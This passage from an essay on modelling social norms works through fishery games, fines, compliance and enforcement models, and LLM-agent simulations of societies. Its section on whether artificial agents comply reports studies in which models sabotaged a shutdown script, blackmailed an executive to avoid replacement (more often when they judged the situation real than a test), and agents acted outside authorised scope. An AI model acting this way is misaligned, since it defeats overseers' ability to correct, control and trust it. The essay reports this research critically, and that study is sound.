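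The richest example, from Ostrom, has two fishers and two fishing spots, one worth 10 and the other 5. Fishers who meet at a spot can stay or leave, and if they meet again they fight. Without further rules, they fight in just over half of cases. Under a rule that the first to arrive keeps the spot, the fighting stops, but both still race to the better spot and the loser has to travel to the other one. Under another rule, a randomly chosen fisher announces a spot before anyone leaves the shore and has a right to it if they go there. The announcer names the better spot and goes there, and the other fisher goes straight to the second spot. Both rules prevent violence, but only the announcement rule also prevents the wasted trip, which would be hard to see from the wording of the rules alone.

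### One rule, four results

A simpler fishery example shows how much the size of a fine matters. Two fishers, Ana and Ben, share a lake, and each decides whether to take a little or a lot. If both take a little, each earns 6. If both take a lot, each earns 3. If only one takes a lot, that fisher earns 9 and the other earns 1. A rule forbids taking a lot, and anyone who breaks it pays an expected fine e, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Neither fisher receives the money from fines.

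Suppose first that Ben takes little. Ana then earns 9 − e by taking much and 6 by taking little, so taking much is better for her if e is below 3. If Ben takes much, she earns 3 − e by taking much and 1 by taking little, so taking much is better only if e is below 2. The same comparison holds for Ben, and it settles every case:

| Expected fine | What the fishers do in equilibrium | What they earn |
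|---|---|---|
| no rule | both take much | 3 and 3 |
| 1 | both take much | 2 and 2 |
| 2.5 | one takes much and the other little | 6.5 and 1 |
| 2.5 | each takes much half the time | 3.5 each on average |
| 4 | both take little | 6 and 6 |

With no rule, or with a fine of e = 1, each fisher does better by taking much, whatever the other does. The small fine therefore changes nobody's behaviour, and each fisher pays 1. With a fine of e = 4, taking little is always better, so nobody pays a fine.

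With e = 2.5, each fisher's best reply is the opposite of the other's choice. This gives two equilibria in which one fisher takes much and earns 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, while the other takes little and earns 1. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. Let p be the probability that Ben takes much. Ana earns an average of 6(1 − p) + 1p = 6 − 5p by taking little and 6.5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 6.5 − 6p by taking much. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 0.5 and an average of 3.5.

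One wording of the rule thus leads to four different results, and raising the fine doesn't steadily improve them. Each increase up to e = 2 makes both fishers poorer, until each earns 1. The medium fine can produce the least equal result, with one fisher earning more than six times as much as the other.

The forecast is also sensitive to errors in the detection probability. A fine of 5 with a detection probability of 0.5 gives e = 2.5. If the true probability were 0.3, both fishers would take much and earn 1.5 each, and if it were 0.7, both would take little and earn 6 each.

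### Choosing between equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the agent needs a reason to expect one rather than another. If it took the first equilibrium its software found, its prediction would be arbitrary.

The outcome of a norm can depend on how people come to meet each other. Suppose Ana and Ben fish together every day and each adjusts to what the other has been doing. If Ben fishes heavily slightly less than half the time, Ana does better by fishing heavily. As she does so more often, Ben does better by fishing less, and they drift towards a lasting arrangement in which she earns 6.5 and he earns 1. In a large village where partners change every day, by contrast, if fewer than half the villagers fish heavily, heavy fishing earns more, so others take it up until the share returns to about half and everyone averages 3.5. The two cases have the same rule, fine and lake, and differ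 only in what Ostrom's framework calls the community.

Existing conventions can also determine what a norm leads to. If everyone expects the older fisher to take a lot, the younger one does best by taking little, so the expectation comes true. The same norm can therefore have different effects in two villages with different habits.

Montes and colleagues also mention correlated equilibrium, in which people act on private advice from a common source. In the fishery, a harbour master could pick one of three plans with equal probability: both take little, only Ana takes much, or only Ben does. He then tells each fisher only their own part. A fisher told to take much knows that the other was told to take little, and earns 6.5 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A fisher told to take little knows that the other is equally likely to have been told either, and averages 3.5 whether they obey or not. Neither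 gains by disobeying, and each averages (6 + 6.5 + 1) / 3 = 4.5. This is better than the mixed equilibrium and needs no higher fine, but both fishers must trust the harbour master.

If the agent has no good reason to expect one equilibrium over the others, it should report all of them. At e = 2.5, an average of 3.5 each would be a poor summary even of the mixed equilibrium, because on half of all days one fisher earns 6.5 and the other earns 1.

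### Trees that grow too fast

The trees soon become too large to build. Two fishers with two options each have 4 possible combinations of moves a day, which makes 64 complete histories after three days and more than a billion billion after thirty. Adding people has the same effect. If each of the forty workers in the packing plant can report a fault or keep quiet, a single round has about 1.1 trillion combinations. The software can build separate parts of a tree on different processors, but the number of parts also grows exponentially. Treating similar people alike helps more. If all forty workers were interchangeable, the agent would only need to know how many reported, which leaves 41 cases.

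A user can also stop the tree early by setting a maximum depth, but this can change the prediction. Suppose there is no rule on the lake, and each fisher takes little until the other takes much, then takes much every day after that. A fisher who cheats gains 3 on that day (9 instead of 6) and loses 3 on every later day (3 instead of 6). If there is always at least an even chance that they will fish together again, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so both can keep taking little and earn 6 a day. This fails if they know which day is the last. Both take much on the last day because cheating can't be punished afterwards. Since they will take much on the last day whatever happens, they have no reason to hold back on the day before either, and so on back to the first. A maximum depth creates such a last day. Unless the user corrects the payoffs where the tree stops, the software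 will predict that each fisher earns 3 a day, when people might manage 6 without a rule.

### People who do not play equilibria

People often don't behave as an equilibrium predicts. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. If a neighbour cooperated, a player earned 10 by defecting and 7 by cooperating; if the neighbour defected, the player earned nothing either way. In any single round, defecting therefore earned at least as much as cooperating, yet players on a regular grid cooperated about 37% of the time.

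An agent can replace the equilibrium with another model of choice. Suppose that at e = 4 each fisher ignores the fine one day in five, out of habit. Both then take little on only 64% of days, and average earnings fall from 6 to 4.76. This is probably a better forecast than perfect compliance, but only if "one day in five" is about right. The agent needs a source for that rate, such as observation or a theory of people's motives.

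Given such a model, the agent can use Monte Carlo simulation instead of building the whole tree. It simulates the interaction many times, drawing each choice and chance event at random, and counts how often each outcome occurs. With ten thousand runs, it can estimate the probability of an outcome to within about one percentage point, however many people take part. An agent could use this method to handle forty workers who differ from each other.

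But small modelling decisions can determine the result. Suppose that at e = 2.5 Ana and Ben both start by taking much, and each then switches to the best reply to what the other did last. If only one of them revises each day, the first to revise switches to taking little and continues to do so, getting 1, while the other continues to take much and gets 6.5. If both revise every day, they switch together between taking much and taking little, and each averages 3.25. A programmer might choose between these schedules without thinking about it. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) makes the related criticism that classical simulations of this type require the modeller to anticipate every factor in people's decisions and write it down.

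Multi-agent reinforcement learning removes some of this work because nobody has to write the decision rules. Each simulated person starts with no strategy, tries actions, and repeats those that earn reward. This can produce strategies that the designer hadn't thought of, such as fishing just outside the area that the warden patrols. The method still needs a definition of what each person wants. It also predicts what a particular learning program would do after perhaps millions of attempts, whereas villagers facing a new rule have a few weeks. And because all the learners change at once, chance events early in training can determine which equilibrium they reach, so the agent has to repeat the training many times.

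### Societies of language-model agents

Researchers can use language models to simulate people without writing decision rules or training agents from scratch. A program gives the model a description of a person and a situation, then treats its output as that person's action. Since the models have learnt from human writing, they may reproduce reactions that a modeller might not think to include, like resentment of a fine or embarrassment at reporting a friend.

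*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) provides an early example from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language-model agents. Some residents start with personal norms, such as not smoking indoors, and try to persuade others. The others pick up possible norms from conversations and from what they see, and their software checks each one for errors and for conflicts with norms they already hold. The norms that pass guide their plans. In repeated runs, every agent came to accept and follow some norms, and conflicts almost vanished. One seasoned smoker gradually accepted the norm against smoking indoors and later reminded another resident of it.

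This is a weak forecast of what people would do. The software instructs every agent to look for norms in its conversations and encourages it to act on those it accepts, so wide acceptance is partly built in. A simulation like this might well predict that a campaign for reporting faults would succeed in any packing plant. Thirty people evaluated the system and were positive overall, but Ren and colleagues did not compare the agents with people living under a similar norm.

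Later work studies norms that require agents to give something up. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents share a resource that can run out. They decide how much effort to put into harvesting it, choose whom to punish, and vote on a community norm. With simple rule-based agents, the simulation runs 100 times per setting across a range of punishment strengths and regrowth rates. With language models, it runs only 10 times per condition, capped at 50 rounds to limit the cost. An agent using such simulations to compare hundreds of possible fines would face the same expense.

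It may be unclear why a simulated society cooperates. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had groups of four agents decide how much of an endowment of 10 to put into a common fund. They also asked each agent privately for versions of Bicchieri's two expectations: what others typically contribute, and what contribution is socially acceptable. The agents consistently agreed more about what people typically do than about what they ought to do. When the researchers replaced a third of the agents with low contributors, behaviour recovered more fully if the norm had been in place for 20 rounds rather than 10. Two societies with equal contributions today might therefore react differently to a new rule or an influx of new members.

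The study's questions about expectations also changed the behaviour they were meant to explain. The agents saw their earlier answers when they made their next decision, and this raised contributions in all four models tested, by between 0.6 and 1.4 out of 10. The models are small and well behind the best available in 2026, and the study has no human comparison.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests the effect of rules directly. Four buyers and four sellers, all language-model agents, traded under five sets of market rules with the same payoffs. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade in a call market, where a central procedure matches sealed offers, and 56.4% when buyers and sellers bargained in random pairs. So the simulated societies do respond to rules, as any method for predicting the effects of norms requires.

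However, the best rule depended on the model. Agents based on Gemini achieved 100% in the call market but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, where traders arrive one after another and can accept standing offers. Agents based on Claude Sonnet did better in the continuous auction (81.4%) than in the call market (63.8%). A designer choosing between these two rules would therefore pick a different one depending on which model they used. Chupilkin treats the result as evidence about these artificial markets and warns against reading the figures as stable facts about human markets.

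### Checking simulated societies against people

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) compared agents based on GPT-4o with human participants in two published experiments. In one experiment, people could pay to punish a stranger's selfishness, and others then decided how much money to entrust to these potential punishers. The basic agents punished every time, which people don't do. Once the researchers gave the agents varied personalities and prompted them to consider what their partner was like, the agents trusted punishers more, as people do, though the effect was only a little over half as large.

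In the second experiment, players contributed to a common fund. In some conditions they could gossip about each other, and in one they could also vote to exclude somebody. The agents from the first study reproduced three of the six main effects in the human data, but missed the extra contributions that exclusion brought about. With an added prompt about the best long-term strategy, the agents reproduced five. With a prompt about emotions instead, they contributed more under gossip alone than under gossip with exclusion, the reverse of what people did.

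The study by Cross and colleagues is the most relevant evidence for an agent that wants to predict the effect of a norm, but it gives only moderate support. They counted a result as reproduced if it had the right direction and was statistically significant, whatever its size. They also chose the strategy prompt after seeing which human effects the agents had missed, so the improved match partly reflects that choice. A fairer test would finalize the agents before using them to predict the results of a new experiment. Cross and colleagues do make new predictions, for example that punishment falls from 65% to 49% when nobody will learn of it, but they did not test them on people.

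Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran nine language models through the network experiment described above. The models produced very different levels of cooperation, and the researchers continued with the one closest to the human average. It reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the stable period that followed, but its simulated players were too much alike. On the regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07, compared with 0.17 among people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* reports a similar gap between people and agents in how much money they entrusted to punishers. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites the same problem in simulated surveys, where responses can match broad averages but vary too little.

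This lack of variety matters a great deal for norms, as a simple threshold model shows. Suppose one of the plant's forty workers will report faults regardless of the others, a second will report once one colleague does, a third once two do, and so on up to the last, who waits for all 39. The first worker sets off the second, who sets off the third, and eventually everyone reports. If every worker instead has roughly the average threshold and waits for about 20 colleagues, nobody reports because nobody will go first. A simulation that gave every worker the correct average threshold would therefore fail to predict the collapse of the norm of silence.

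The same study also tested the simulation on something closer to a change of rules. In some conditions players kept the same neighbours, and in others their neighbours changed every round. Changing neighbours reduced human cooperation on both types of network, from 0.37 to 0.29 on the grid and from 0.41 to 0.32 on an irregular network. Simulated cooperation also fell on the grid, from 0.29 to 0.24, but rose on the irregular network, from 0.31 to 0.36. The simulated trajectories seem to come from single runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, for an agent choosing between two arrangements, predicting which one leads to more cooperation matters more than predicting the average level. The model was picked for its realistic average, but it predicted the wrong direction of change on the irregular network.

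*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) rightly validates the effect of an intervention against a human field experiment. More studies like this would show for which kinds of norm the simulations can be trusted. Until then, it seems sound to follow the advice in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and use simulations to generate hypotheses and as a first test before a field experiment. In the packing plant, a simulation might suggest that a bonus for reporting would lead workers to loosen guards themselves. Management could then try the bonus on one shift for a month and count the faults.

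## Modelling who complies with a norm, and why

Any forecast of a norm's effects depends on an assumption about who will comply. In the packing plant, the written duty to report faults prevents every expected injury if all forty workers obey it, but few if most of them ignore it. Researchers have modelled the choice to comply in several ways, and these models can give different predictions for the same rule in the same plant.

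### Obeying a norm and happening to act as it asks

A worker may report a loose machine guard out of written duty, because he enjoys talking to the mechanic, or because he wants to get a colleague into trouble, and the entry in the fault log looks the same in each case.

Malle and colleagues define compliance strictly: the agent must know that enough people follow the norm and demand that others follow it, and must try to follow it for that reason. This excludes people who follow a norm by coincidence, but also a worker who reports faults only to avoid a fine. For written rules, a broader definition works better, in which an agent complies with a norm by acting as it requires because it is in force. The motive can be avoiding a fine, meeting colleagues' expectations or respect for the rule. An operator whose press won't start while its guard is open is not complying with a norm, because she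 has no way to disobey.

A worker's reason for reporting a fault does not affect how many injuries the report prevents today, because the mechanic repairs the guard either way, but it does help predict what happens when the rule changes. If management repeals the duty to report, the worker who likes talking to the mechanic will keep reporting, and the one who feared the fine will probably stop. An agent that counted every report as compliance would therefore overestimate the rule's effect. If four workers reported faults before the rule and thirteen do afterwards, the rule explains at most the nine new reporters, and fewer if something else also changed.

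### Deterrence

The simplest model treats compliance as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability of detection, F the size of the penalty and g what a person gains by breaking the norm. The person complies if

p × F > g.

*Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, describes self-interested agents that plan ahead and break a norm when they expect a higher reward from breaking it than from complying.

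In the plant, a worker who keeps quiet gains by avoiding a month of being shunned. Suppose that four of the forty workers report faults regardless. For the other 36, being shunned is as bad as losing between 0 and 40 euros, with the amounts spread evenly over that range. With a fine of 50 euros and a detection probability of 0.2, the expected fine is 10 euros. For a quarter of the 36, being shunned is less bad than losing 10 euros, so these nine comply and 13 workers now report faults. If every worker notices the same number of the plant's 120 faults a year, expected injuries fall from 2.16 to 1.62.

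Replacing the 36 workers with 36 copies of the average worker would change the model's predictions. The average worker would lose 20 euros by being shunned, so at an expected fine of 10 euros the model predicts that nobody complies. If management raised the detection probability to 0.5, the expected fine would be 25 euros and the model would predict that all 36 comply, when the true number is 22 or 23.

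The formula also treats a 1 in 5 chance of losing 50 euros the same as a 1 in 50 chance of losing 500. Some workers would ignore the rarer fine, and others would be terrified of it because they couldn't pay.

People act on how likely they think they are to be caught, and that estimate may be wrong. Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, study agents that have to learn how closely a norm is monitored. Learning of this kind can correct underestimates of the risk while leaving overestimates in place. A worker who fails to report a fault once and is unlucky enough to be caught may conclude that management sees everything. She then reports every fault and never finds out that she was wrong, whereas a worker who underestimates the risk keeps breaking the rule and gradually collects better evidence.

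Deterrence explains some compliance, but people also restrain themselves when nobody can punish them. In the network experiment that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues drew on, players often cooperated even though nobody could fine them and defecting never earned them less in a round than cooperating. A pure deterrence model predicts almost no cooperation under those conditions.

### Norm-sensitive utility

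In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri adds a term to a person's utility for the harm that violations cause. In slightly simplified notation, person i's utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − kᵢ × L.

Here πᵢ is i's own material payoff, such as money. L is the largest loss anyone suffers because somebody else broke the norm, compared with what they would have received if that person had complied. If nobody broke the norm, L is zero. The parameter kᵢ ≥ 0 measures how sensitive i is to the norm. Since L covers everyone's violations, a person can be upset by her own misconduct or other people's.

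In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 6 and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector earns 9 and the other player nothing. The norm requires a player to cooperate if the other one does. Defecting against a cooperator reduces the cooperator's payoff by 6, so this term lowers the defector's utility from 9 to 9 − 6k. Cooperating gives 6, which is better if k is above 0.5. If both defect, neither has broken the norm, so each still gets 3.

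So if both players have a k above 0.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and mutual defection still is too. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then gives an average utility of 6q − 6k(1 − q), since a cooperator who meets a defector earns nothing and also resents the violation. Defecting gives (9 − 6k)q + 3(1 − q). Cooperating is at least as good when

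q ≥ 1/2 + 1/(4k).

A player with k = 1 cooperates only if she thinks the other player is at least 75% likely to cooperate. With k = 2, 62.5% is enough. These thresholds express Bicchieri's conditional preference in numbers, since the player cares about the norm but will still break it if she expects others to.

But the formula accounts for a norm's influence only where breaking the norm leaves somebody worse off, so it can't explain why people follow rules about dress or table manners. It also needs a value of k for each person, which an observer can't infer from a single choice, because a player who defects may have a low k or may distrust the other player.

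### Agents with a threshold of willingness

Many designers build agents from beliefs, desires and intentions: what the agent takes to be true, the states it tries to bring about, and the plans it has committed to. In this design, a norm can affect behaviour by creating a new desire. Criado, Argente and colleagues model this with numbers between 0 and 1 in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*.

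Their agent first estimates how certain it is that the norm applies. In the simplest version, this is the average of its certainty that the norm's condition holds, its certainty that the norm hasn't expired, and its confidence that the norm is in force in this society. The last could come from the reputation of whoever told the agent about the norm. The agent then assigns a number to its motive for complying. For an egoistic agent, this is 1 if it already has some desire for what the norm requires and 0 otherwise. The norm's strength is the average of certainty and motive.

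Suppose two egoistic workers have each noticed a fault. Both are 0.9 certain that the fault is real, 0.9 certain that the reporting deadline has not passed, and 0.6 certain that management is serious about the new rule. Their certainty that the norm applies is therefore 0.8. The first worker has a weak desire of 0.3 to see faults reported, so her motive is 1 and the norm's strength is (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9. The second has no such desire, so for him the strength is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.

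The agent then turns the norm into a desire by setting its desire for the required state to the larger of its old desire and the norm's strength. This gives 0.9 for the first worker and 0.4 for the second. But Criado and colleagues say that an egoist should accept only norms that serve its goals, and the second worker now has a moderate desire to follow one that doesn't. This problem is solved if the agent forms the desire only when its willingness to comply passes a threshold, as in a 2010 normative design by Criado's group that Montes describes in her thesis. With a threshold of 0.5, the first worker would want to report the fault and the second would ignore the rule.

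Accepting a norm also weakens the agent's aversion to what the norm requires, because the strengths of the desire to comply and the aversion may not add up to more than 1. If the first worker's aversion to reporting was 0.5, it drops to 0.1. This keeps the agent's desires consistent, but it is doubtful as a model of a person, because the worker knows that reporting will mean eating lunch alone for a month whether or not she accepts the rule.

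The plant also has two contradictory norms, since management requires reports and the workers forbid them. Criado and colleagues treat this contradiction as a strain between the norms. The agent then looks for the set of beliefs and norms that fits together best, and drops the rest. The outcome depends heavily on the weights in these averages, which the designer fixes in advance. The paper contains no experiment and leaves emotions such as shame and gratitude for later work.

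As Montes explains, Szabo and colleagues extended this design in 2020 by adding values. The agent scores how well the state a norm requires fits its values as a whole, and this score contributes to its willingness to comply. A worker who cares a lot about security could then pass the threshold even if she gains nothing else by reporting.

The forecast now uses values in two ways. The workers' own values help to predict whether they comply, and the agent scores the result by the value it is using to judge the norm. An agent that confused the two uses might assume that people will obey a safety rule because the rule is good for safety.

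### Planning with penalties

So far each worker has faced a single choice, but a penalty can also affect what someone is able to do later. A Markov decision process represents this kind of problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The value V of a state s is the best total reward an agent can expect from there on:

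V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the agent picks the action a that gives the largest sum.

A normative Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with norms added. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, by Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, each norm has a penalty, a probability that the authorities will detect a violation, and optionally a forced move to another state. The planner subtracts the expected penalty from the reward and accounts for the forced move.

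Suppose that a worker would lose 15 euros' worth of comfort by reporting a fault. If she keeps quiet, she has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 50 euros. The expected fine is 10 euros, so she keeps quiet. If management also suspends the machine certificate of anyone it catches, being caught costs her another 5 euros a shift for the next 20 shifts. The expected cost of silence is then 0.2 × (50 + 100) = 30 euros, so she reports the fault.

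A worker who plans ahead can also stop looking at the guards, since the duty applies only to workers who have noticed a fault. That may cost her nothing, compared with 15 euros for reporting and 30 for keeping quiet. The plant would then have no violations on record and no reports. A model in which she could only report or keep quiet would leave out this third option.

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, compare norm-compliant agents, which always obey, with self-interested agents, which obey when it benefits them. The framework measures how much agents lose by obeying a norm, and the experiments vary the penalties and the chance of detection.

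The mix of these two types can matter as much as the fine. If all 36 undecided workers in the plant are self-interested, a quarter of them report faults under the 50-euro fine. With the four who report regardless, that makes thirteen reporters out of forty, and expected injuries are 1.62 a year. If half of the 36 always obey official rules, those eighteen report, and so do a quarter of the other eighteen. This raises the total to 26 or 27 reporters and lowers expected injuries to about 0.81 a year.

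In the earlier simulation by Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, self-interested agents travelled along lanes in which norms fixed the direction of movement. The agents knew the probability of detection but couldn't see one another. With ten agents, fines brought in more money than enforcement cost as long as the detection probability stayed below about 0.09, and profit was highest at 0.03. Fagundes and colleagues warn that so little monitoring may leave many agents getting in each other's way. Fines bring in money only when agents break the norm, so an authority that looked at its income could easily think a widely ignored norm was working well.

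These models need a lot of computation when there are many norms, because the planner has to track which ones apply in every state. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues reduce this computation in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* by giving a robot a separate small plan for each set of norms that can apply together. The robot may still choose to break a norm and accept the penalty. Switching between plans can trap the robot in a loop, because one plan may send it to a place where another plan sends it back. When the robot detects a loop, it switches to a plan that covers both sets of norms.

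### Why averages mislead

People often decide whether to comply by looking at how many others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, set out the kind of threshold model used earlier for the plant's forty workers. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the others follow one after another until all 100 are rioting.

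Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 ends the riot at one rioter. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

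The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In this simple version nobody who has joined in drops out again.

Besides the uniform crowd, Granovetter considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Under his rule, the process stops at about 4 people out of 100 if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins in if it is 13. An agent that knew only the average threshold, even from a perfect survey, could not predict which of these would happen.

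The outcome also depends on chance. Suppose that each of the 100 people has a threshold drawn at random from 0 to 99, so the crowd matches the original example only on average. There is then less than a 3% chance that all 100 act and a 37% chance that nobody does. An agent that knows only the general distribution of thresholds should therefore simulate many possible groups and report the range of results.

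The same arithmetic applies when the plant's norm of silence collapses. But real workers observe only the few people near them, and may go quiet again if the first person to speak up fares badly over the next month.

### Norms that most people privately reject

Under pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but think the others support it. Everyone who follows the norm gives the others false evidence of support for it. To a newcomer at the plant, the workforce would seem to approve of silence.

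This is a serious problem for an agent that tries to learn people's values from their behaviour. Suppose the pallet robot considers two explanations of the workers' silence. Either most of them approve of it, or most dislike it and fear being shunned. If both explanations predict that nine faults in ten will go unreported, each silence is equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule the robot's confidence in them should not change, even after ten years of watching. A robot that assumed people act as they prefer would wrongly become certain that most workers approve.

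Granovetter, writing about thresholds, similarly warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. He suggests that his model may be most useful where people on average strongly favour an action that nobody takes.

So the robot needs evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. Malle and colleagues argue that watching people is usually not enough to estimate how many obey a norm, and that an agent should also ask them about it. A worker who fears her colleagues may not answer honestly in front of them, so an anonymous survey would work better. It should ask separately what the worker herself thinks is right, what she believes others do, and what she believes others approve of. The experiments in *Why people follow rules* (2025) measure the last two separately, as well as how each participant's willingness to follow a rule changes with them. In the plant, a large gap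 between the workers' own views and what they believe about each other would suggest pluralistic ignorance.

Malle and colleagues also note that when norms change, people may still strongly demand a behaviour after fewer of them practise it. An agent that measured only the demand would then overestimate compliance.

Publishing the survey may not be enough to end the silence. It corrects what workers believe about each other's opinions, but a worker who is waiting to see five colleagues report a fault has still seen none. Whether the norm collapses then depends on how the workers' thresholds are distributed.

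### Whether artificial agents comply

A planning agent like the one Fagundes and Krishnamoorthy describe complies when it calculates that compliance is the better choice, so a designer can work out in advance when it will break a rule. Agents that learn by trial and error need a penalty during training. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. A good reason to use penalties is that an agent rewarded for each act of compliance might create occasions to comply. Their case studies include duties that arise only after a violation, as in Chisholm's paradox.

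Language-model agents are harder to predict. They usually get their rules as sentences in a prompt, with no stated penalty, and have no utility function that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to measure how often they comply.

*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), by the non-profit Palisade Research, tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down. The models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that a script would soon shut their computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to allow it. Later that year, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that the models faced two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that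 the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared. So at least part of the apparent disobedience came from a badly drafted rule.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models a stronger reason to misbehave. An agent with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models blackmailed him. An explicit rule against using personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much rarer but didn't eliminate it. In one analysis, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that compliance during a test may be a poor guide to compliance in use.

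All of these figures come from models well behind the best now available and from scenarios designed to provoke violations, so they aren't estimates of how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Newer models can still break rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test acted outside their authorised scope. A modeller who includes language-model agents in a forecast should measure compliance for the particular model, the exact wording of the rule and the competing goal.

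### Varying the compliance assumptions

A modeller rarely knows which account of compliance is right for a given group, but she can run the forecast under several accounts and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

Suppose the plant's management is choosing between two versions of the duty to report, one with the 50-euro fine and a detection probability of 0.2, and one with no fine but an anonymous box for reports. The box lowers the cost of reporting for the 36 undecided workers from between 0 and 40 euros to between 0 and 10. Some cost may remain because they may still come under suspicion. Without either rule, the plant expects 2.16 injuries a year.

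| Assumption about the 36 undecided workers | Expected injuries with the fine | Expected injuries with the box |
|---|---|---|
| all of them obey | 0 | 0 |
| they respond only to the fine | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| they respond only to the fine and think detection is 0.05 | 2.03 | 2.16 |
| half of them would also give up 10 euros to obey an official rule | 1.35 | 1.08 |

In the last row, the eighteen workers who respect official rules all use the box, because reporting costs them less than 10 euros. With the fine, only half of them comply, namely those for whom being shunned would cost less than 20 euros.

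The fine reduces injuries under every assumption in the table, though in one case by very little. It is less clear which rule is better, since the fine does better in two rows and the box in one. An agent could therefore tell management that the fine is likely to do some good, but it shouldn't recommend the fine over the box until it knows how many workers would follow an official rule for its own sake. A trial of the box on one shift would help it find out, because with no fine in place the undecided workers have little other reason to use the box.

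## Modelling who enforces a norm, and what enforcement does

Most formal models of norms include sanctions but not the agents who impose them. The deterrence formula p × F > g takes the probability of detection as given, and the "or else" field of an ADICO rule records a fine without naming anyone to collect it. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, describe a similar gap in research on programs that generate norms for groups of agents. Once a program has found a suitable set of norms, researchers assume either that agents will adopt them or that the system will regiment them. But in the packing plant, someone has to find out that a worker kept quiet about a fault and then fine him, and that person may prefer not to.

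### A fine that nobody collects

In the two-fisher game, Ana and Ben each earn 6 if both take little and 3 if both take much. If only one takes much, that fisher earns 9 and the other earns 1. An expected fine of 4 led both to take little, but the example left the enforcer unspecified.

Suppose now that the fishers have to enforce the norm themselves. After the catch, each sees what the other took and can fine the other for taking a lot. The fine reduces the offender's payoff by 4. Imposing it reduces the other fisher's payoff by 1, say because it means an unpleasant hour at the harbour. Neither fisher receives the money.

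Backward induction starts with the last decision. If Ben has taken much, Ana can fine him, but the fish are already landed, so she doesn't, because fining him would leave her 1 poorer and change nothing else. Ben can work this out before he leaves the shore, and Ana can work out the same about him. The possibility of a fine therefore deters neither of them, and both take much and earn 3.

If each fisher could commit in advance to fining the other for taking much, each would do better by taking little, whatever the other did. Ana would earn 6 instead of 5 if Ben took little, and 0 instead of −2 if he took much. Both would then take little, and neither would have to impose a fine. Even without that commitment, "take little, and fine anyone who doesn't" is a Nash equilibrium, since neither fisher gains by being the only one to abandon it. An agent that looked for Nash equilibria without working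 backwards could therefore predict full compliance because of a threat that neither fisher would carry out.

Enforcing a norm creates a second-order free-rider problem. The original problem is that everyone benefits from restraint but would rather leave it to others. Enforcement has the same problem, because the burden falls on one person while the whole group benefits. In a village of fifty, the fisher who fines an offender bears all of that burden but gets a small part of the benefit.

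If Ana could keep the fine, she would have a reason to impose it. She would also have a reason to fine Ben when he had taken little, unless somebody checked her claims, and that person would need a reason to check.

### Axelrod's metanorms

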